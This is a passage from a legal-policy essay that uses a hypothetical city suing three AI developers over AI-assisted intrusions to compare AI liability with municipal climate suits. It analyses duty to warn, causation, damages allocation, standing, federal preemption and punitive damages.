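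This duty would cover little of the security costs, because in most of the 200 intrusions no developer knew the target. It would hardly apply to Cedar, which cannot see what people do with its model. If the duty depended on what a developer actually knew, Alder would have a reason not to check its logs. A judge would therefore have to extend the duty to what a careful developer should have noticed.

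### Warning people who never use the product

An intruder may steal the tax records of a resident who has never used any of the three models. A notice on the developer's website would protect her only if someone else acted on it.

Honest customers might respond to a warning by limiting where their agents go, but criminals would see it as a reason to use the product. The city's security staff could make the most use of a warning, because they can install updates, disconnect old machines and watch for a particular method of attack. The city could also say that its own staff relied on the reassuring summaries, which would give it a direct deception claim that needs no duty to warn. Climate plaintiffs have rarely had such a simple claim.

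Publicly warning that an AI model can exploit a certain software flaw also helps attackers find it, a risk that warnings about petrol did not carry. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and give it time to repair the flaw. A sensible duty to warn might require a private warning at once and a public one later, which is more complicated than requiring a label.

Warnings about the worst harms are useful mainly to the government, but tort law handles warnings to regulators awkwardly. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consulting firm had misled the Food and Drug Administration to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claims because policing fraud against a federal agency is the agency's own job. AI developers could rely less on *Buckman* today, since no federal agency has to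 approve a model under a comparable statute. The precedent would be more useful to them if Congress passed such a statute.

A California statute addresses part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the payroll attack falls far short. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the statute, but the city could still use it to argue that a reasonable developer warns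 the authorities.

The city's damages claim would be much less promising if it rested on what voters, rather than its own staff, would have done if warned. The city would have to prove that if developers had been franker, people would have elected different officials, who would have passed laws that prevented the intrusions. Justice Gould thought no jury could answer that kind of question about oil companies and Congress, and it is no easier to answer about AI developers.

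### Causation without a ton of carbon dioxide

Logs can make a single intrusion easier to trace to its source than a flood. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of Municipal Climate Litigation Against Energy Companies* contrasts climate plaintiffs with smokers, who could connect a cancer to the brands they had smoked for decades. If Alder's records contain the commands that shut down the payroll system, the city can connect its harm to a specific source, as the smokers could.

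Cedar's model leaves no such record with its developer. Ramakrishnan points out that victims will often struggle to show that an attacker used a particular downloadable model, and that this gives developers a perverse reason to release models for download, the riskier option. Under a negligence rule, the developer would at least have to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury would find the release careless.

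The city must also connect the attack to the missing warning, as well as to the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who mainly studies climate law, has argued that this kind of requirement will defeat many negligence suits against AI developers. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible when nobody understands the model's inner workings. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable.

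Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the proof of causation they require when the usual rule would shut out a class of deserving plaintiffs, as with the presumption that people heed warnings. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks similar reasoning could help victims of an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure when the evidence is weak.

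The city may not need much help proving that honesty would have prevented harm from the payroll attack. Its head of security can testify that she would have replaced the old server if Alder had published the real test result, and a jury can compare this with what she did after earlier warnings. Nobody could estimate what share of the harm from oil honesty would have prevented, but here that share depends largely on one department's decisions.

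The extra $6 million a year is another matter. Using the same method as the earlier flood example, the damages would be

*D = C × a × s × h*

where *C* is the extra cost, *a* the share of it due to AI, *s* one developer's share of the AI harm and *h* the share that honest warnings would have prevented. The city's accountants can supply *C*, but here *a* and *s* are contestable too.

Even *a* is hard to estimate, because AI also helps defenders. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers can repair the flaws they hear about. To isolate AI's effect, an expert would have to imagine a city that faced no AI-assisted attackers but also lacked those repairs.

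As for *s*, AI has no unit like a ton of carbon dioxide, because a million words of output might be love poems or working attack code. Suppose half of the $6 million is due to AI and honest warnings would have prevented a fifth of that half, leaving $600,000 to divide. Suppose also, in the city's favor, that no other company's models were involved. Investigators have matched 30 of the 200 intrusions to Alder's logs and 10 to Birch's.

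| How the court divides the $600,000 | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue from AI | $300,000 (50%) | $270,000 (45%) | $30,000 (5%) |
| By estimated use of each model | $180,000 (30%) | $120,000 (20%) | $300,000 (50%) |
| By intrusions matched to logs | $450,000 (75%) | $150,000 (25%) | Nothing |

The last row looks the most rigorous but may be the least fair, because Alder pays the most partly for having kept good records, while Cedar avoids paying by having kept none. Dividing by revenue also favours Cedar, which gives its model away. Dividing by use seems fairer, but people run Cedar's model on their own machines and nobody knows how often.

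*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers market-share liability as one of the existing doctrines that might handle AI harms. In the DES cases, each company's sales were a reasonable measure of the danger it had created. But AI models differ in how well they hack and how often they refuse to, and market share measures neither. A court could weight each developer's share by its model's score on a hacking test, though the developers would then dispute the test.

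The city might instead cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and only one of them could have fired the shot that hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. That rule works best when everyone who might be responsible is in court. Whoever carried out each of the 160 unmatched intrusions might have used Cedar's model, a fourth developer's model, or no AI.

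A catastrophe could be easier to trace than the security bill, if one model planned and carried it out and the logs survived. Gould's objection that no single sale of fuel creates a foreseeable risk to any identifiable person would also not apply, because releasing one sufficiently dangerous model might endanger everyone who drinks a city's water. But if many companies' systems gradually took over running the water supply and failed together, the problems of proof would again resemble those in the climate suits, without a common unit like tons of emissions to measure each company's contribution.

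### Money already spent and attacks only feared

The $3 million payroll loss would satisfy the injury requirement for standing in federal court with little dispute, and it would be traceable to Alder through the logs.

The city has also already spent the money on security, but that isn't always enough for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had paid for precautions against government surveillance, such as travelling to meet people instead of telephoning them. The Supreme Court held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. The city has a better case because intruders have already broken in 200 times. It would have more trouble with traceability. A judge who followed Armstrong's reasoning in *Kivalina* would want a link between these three developers and the rising security bill, while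 the Second Circuit's approach would let the city begin by alleging that the developers had contributed to it.

The city could not seek damages in federal court for a feared attack on its water supply. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose files had gone to other businesses seek damages for the false label, because the rest had faced only a risk that never came about. If the danger were imminent and substantial enough, the city could ask for an injunction instead, but it would need to explain what order against three developers would protect its water.

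State judges can ignore these federal rules, but they may still dismiss much of the case because negligence covers only certain kinds of damage. Ramakrishnan gives an example close to the city's, in which a malfunctioning model keeps getting into a company's database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. He concludes that current tort law gives the company no remedy, and that a court would have to create a new duty, perhaps by borrowing from the federal hacking statute.

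He relies on *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee had emailed criticism of Intel to thousands of its staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not trespass because the emails had not damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. The payroll attack clearly meets that test for trespass, but many of the minor intrusions might not.

Cities may also be unable to recover the cost of emergency services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway pay for an evacuation after tank cars derailed, reasoning that taxpayers normally bear such costs. Many courts follow this rule, though some make exceptions for public nuisances. The city would therefore probably describe its spending as repairs to its own property wherever that was accurate.

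The city could also rely on pollution law. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people living near a landfill had drunk water contaminated with toxic chemicals but were not yet ill. California's Supreme Court held that such people can recover the reasonable cost of medical checks. The city could argue that monitoring a network after a break-in is similar. It might then recover some of its security costs, but a city that bought the monitoring before any break-in could not use the argument.

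### Federal law has no Clean Air Act for AI

Judges in New York and Maryland barred climate suits partly because Congress had given the EPA authority over emissions. No federal statute gives an agency comparable power over AI models. The closest statute for computer intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access a crime and lets some victims sue. The Act expressly rules out claims under it for negligently designed software, so the city could not use it to sue a developer for careless design, but the exclusion does not mention state tort law.

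President Trump has acted mainly through orders and agreements. In December 2025 he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government early access to developers' best models. On September 29 leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the president, and six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

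| Federal measure | Status | Would it bar the city's claims? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Instructions to federal agencies | No, though a court might accept an argument the task force makes |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access for the government | No |
| September 2026 accord | Voluntary commitments | No |
| House draft, June 2026 | Not law | Perhaps, depending on its wording |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not law | Perhaps, depending on its wording |

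Lawfare argued in October 2026 that the government had in practice begun licensing AI models, because in June it had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of them. This use of export controls is the closest equivalent to the EPA's permits, but export controls concern national security, not what a developer tells a city, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

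The accord might even help the city's case. A jury may consider what responsible companies in an industry do, so a developer that signed the accord and ignored its safety commitments would look careless. If the developer advertised those commitments, it might also face a deception claim.

The Supreme Court has been reluctant to let an absence of federal rules block tort suits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and hitting its propeller. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, but the justices unanimously let her widower sue the engine's maker under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court upheld a state's power to award punitive damages over plutonium contamination, although nuclear safety was a federal subject. Killough cited *Silkwood* in his dissent from Booth's ruling to argue that Congress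 would hardly remove every remedy for illegal conduct without mentioning it.

Congress could change this. A bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

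The Senate draft comes closer to the Clean Air Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The power to block a model's release is much like the EPA's authority over a power plant. Developers could then argue that a jury should not call a release careless after the government had allowed it. The city could answer that permission to sell a product does not include permission to mislead people about it, an argument that plaintiffs made successfully in *Altria*.

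Small differences in wording could decide whether either bill affects the city. In *Sprietsma*, the boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on equipment, and the justices read that phrase to exclude judge-made tort law. In cigarette and medical device cases, they read a ban on state "requirements" to cover jury awards as well. A bill that overrides "state laws on AI development" would lead to a similar dispute, and the city would also argue that misleading the public is not development.

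Neither bill looked close to passing in the autumn. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found more lawmakers willing to regulate but no quick path to doing so. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs.

### How far a constitutional ruling in Suncor could reach

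The oil companies' constitutional argument could affect AI without any new statute. They contend that no state may apply its own law to harm caused by worldwide emissions. Alder might train a model in California, run it on servers in Virginia and sell access to an intruder in Romania who attacks a city in Colorado. Tran (2026) argues that cross-border harms are inherent in AI and should not be treated as exceptions. If the Supreme Court held that states cannot award damages when most of the relevant conduct happened outside the state, few large AI claims would survive.

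A ruling for the oil companies would probably be narrow. The companies rely on a century of cases in which federal common law governed pollution between states, and computer intrusions and misleading product claims have no such history. The justices could therefore rule for the companies without saying much about software. They would have a strong reason to keep the ruling narrow, since a broad rule would also threaten ordinary suits over drugs and cars.

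A Commerce Clause argument would be easier to extend to AI because it does not depend on pollution. In the Maryland case, the federal government and 24 states argued that this clause of the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate trade, barred the climate claims. Killough replied that a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. He thought a rule against deceptive marketing would easily pass. The December 2025 order also directed the AI task force to make Commerce Clause arguments. Under Killough's test, the city's deception claim would be fairly safe, but an order forbidding Alder to release a model anywhere would be much harder to defend.

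### Whether oil is the right comparison

For deliberate hacking, guns may be a closer comparison than oil. From the late 1990s, dozens of cities and counties sued gun makers over the public cost of shootings. Indiana's Supreme Court let Gary's suit continue in 2003, but the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's in 2004. In 2005 Congress protected the industry from most suits over criminal misuse of its products. The AI suit has the same kind of plaintiff, similar costs and a criminal between the seller and the victim. The gun litigation also suggests what Congress might do if many cities sued AI developers at once. Oil is the better comparison when ordinary customers use many companies' systems as intended and the damage accumulates.

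Developers will object that, unlike the oil companies, they have warned the public loudly. A general warning would not excuse softening a particular test result. Lawsuits can, however, discourage developers from looking for dangers at all. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to prove causation, and gains knowledge that can lead to punitive damages. He finds this especially troubling in AI because society depends on these companies to discover the risks.

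The city's suit seeks to hold a company liable for hiding what it found, so a developer could avoid similar liability by not running the test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages when a developer has injured someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or not employed independent investigators. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also say in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI companies reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance.

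The benefits of AI and fossil fuels also differ, though less than developers might claim, since fossil fuels brought heat, transport and much of modern industry. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets a court consider the good a model does for people other than its maker. That good matters to a claim that Alder should never have released its model, but it matters little to a claim that Alder should have described the model accurately, because the city could have had both the benefits and the warning.

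The biggest difference may be how quickly AI changes. Baltimore waited nearly eight years for a ruling that it had no case, and OpenAI had published its first GPT model only a month before the city sued. If the AI suit took as long, the court would be ruling on software that was no longer in use. The evidence would be more recent, though. Baltimore needed papers from the 1970s, while Alder's engineers could testify about a test they ran the previous year.

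After a true catastrophe, even a quick court could come too late. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the larger risks they took. Suppose that releasing a model created a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 1-in-100 chance of an incident like the payroll attack. The punitive award in the smaller case would be

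*P = (chance of disaster × cost of disaster) ÷ chance of the smaller incident*

which comes to $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion. That is more than 30,000 times the city's $3 million payroll loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's idea makes economic sense, but for the rarest and worst risks it would need either a very different reading of the Constitution or some other way of charging developers, such as compulsory insurance.

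Ramakrishnan has a different objection to strict liability for disasters. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability either disaster bankrupts the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company had been careful. He adds that a developer already facing ruin from one disaster may rush into riskier work in the hope of earning enough to survive.

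He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers before anything goes wrong. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) also favours oversight in advance, combined with legislation and lawsuits. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. This disagreement matters most for the water supply, because an ordinary verdict against Alder would repay the city in full for the payroll attack.
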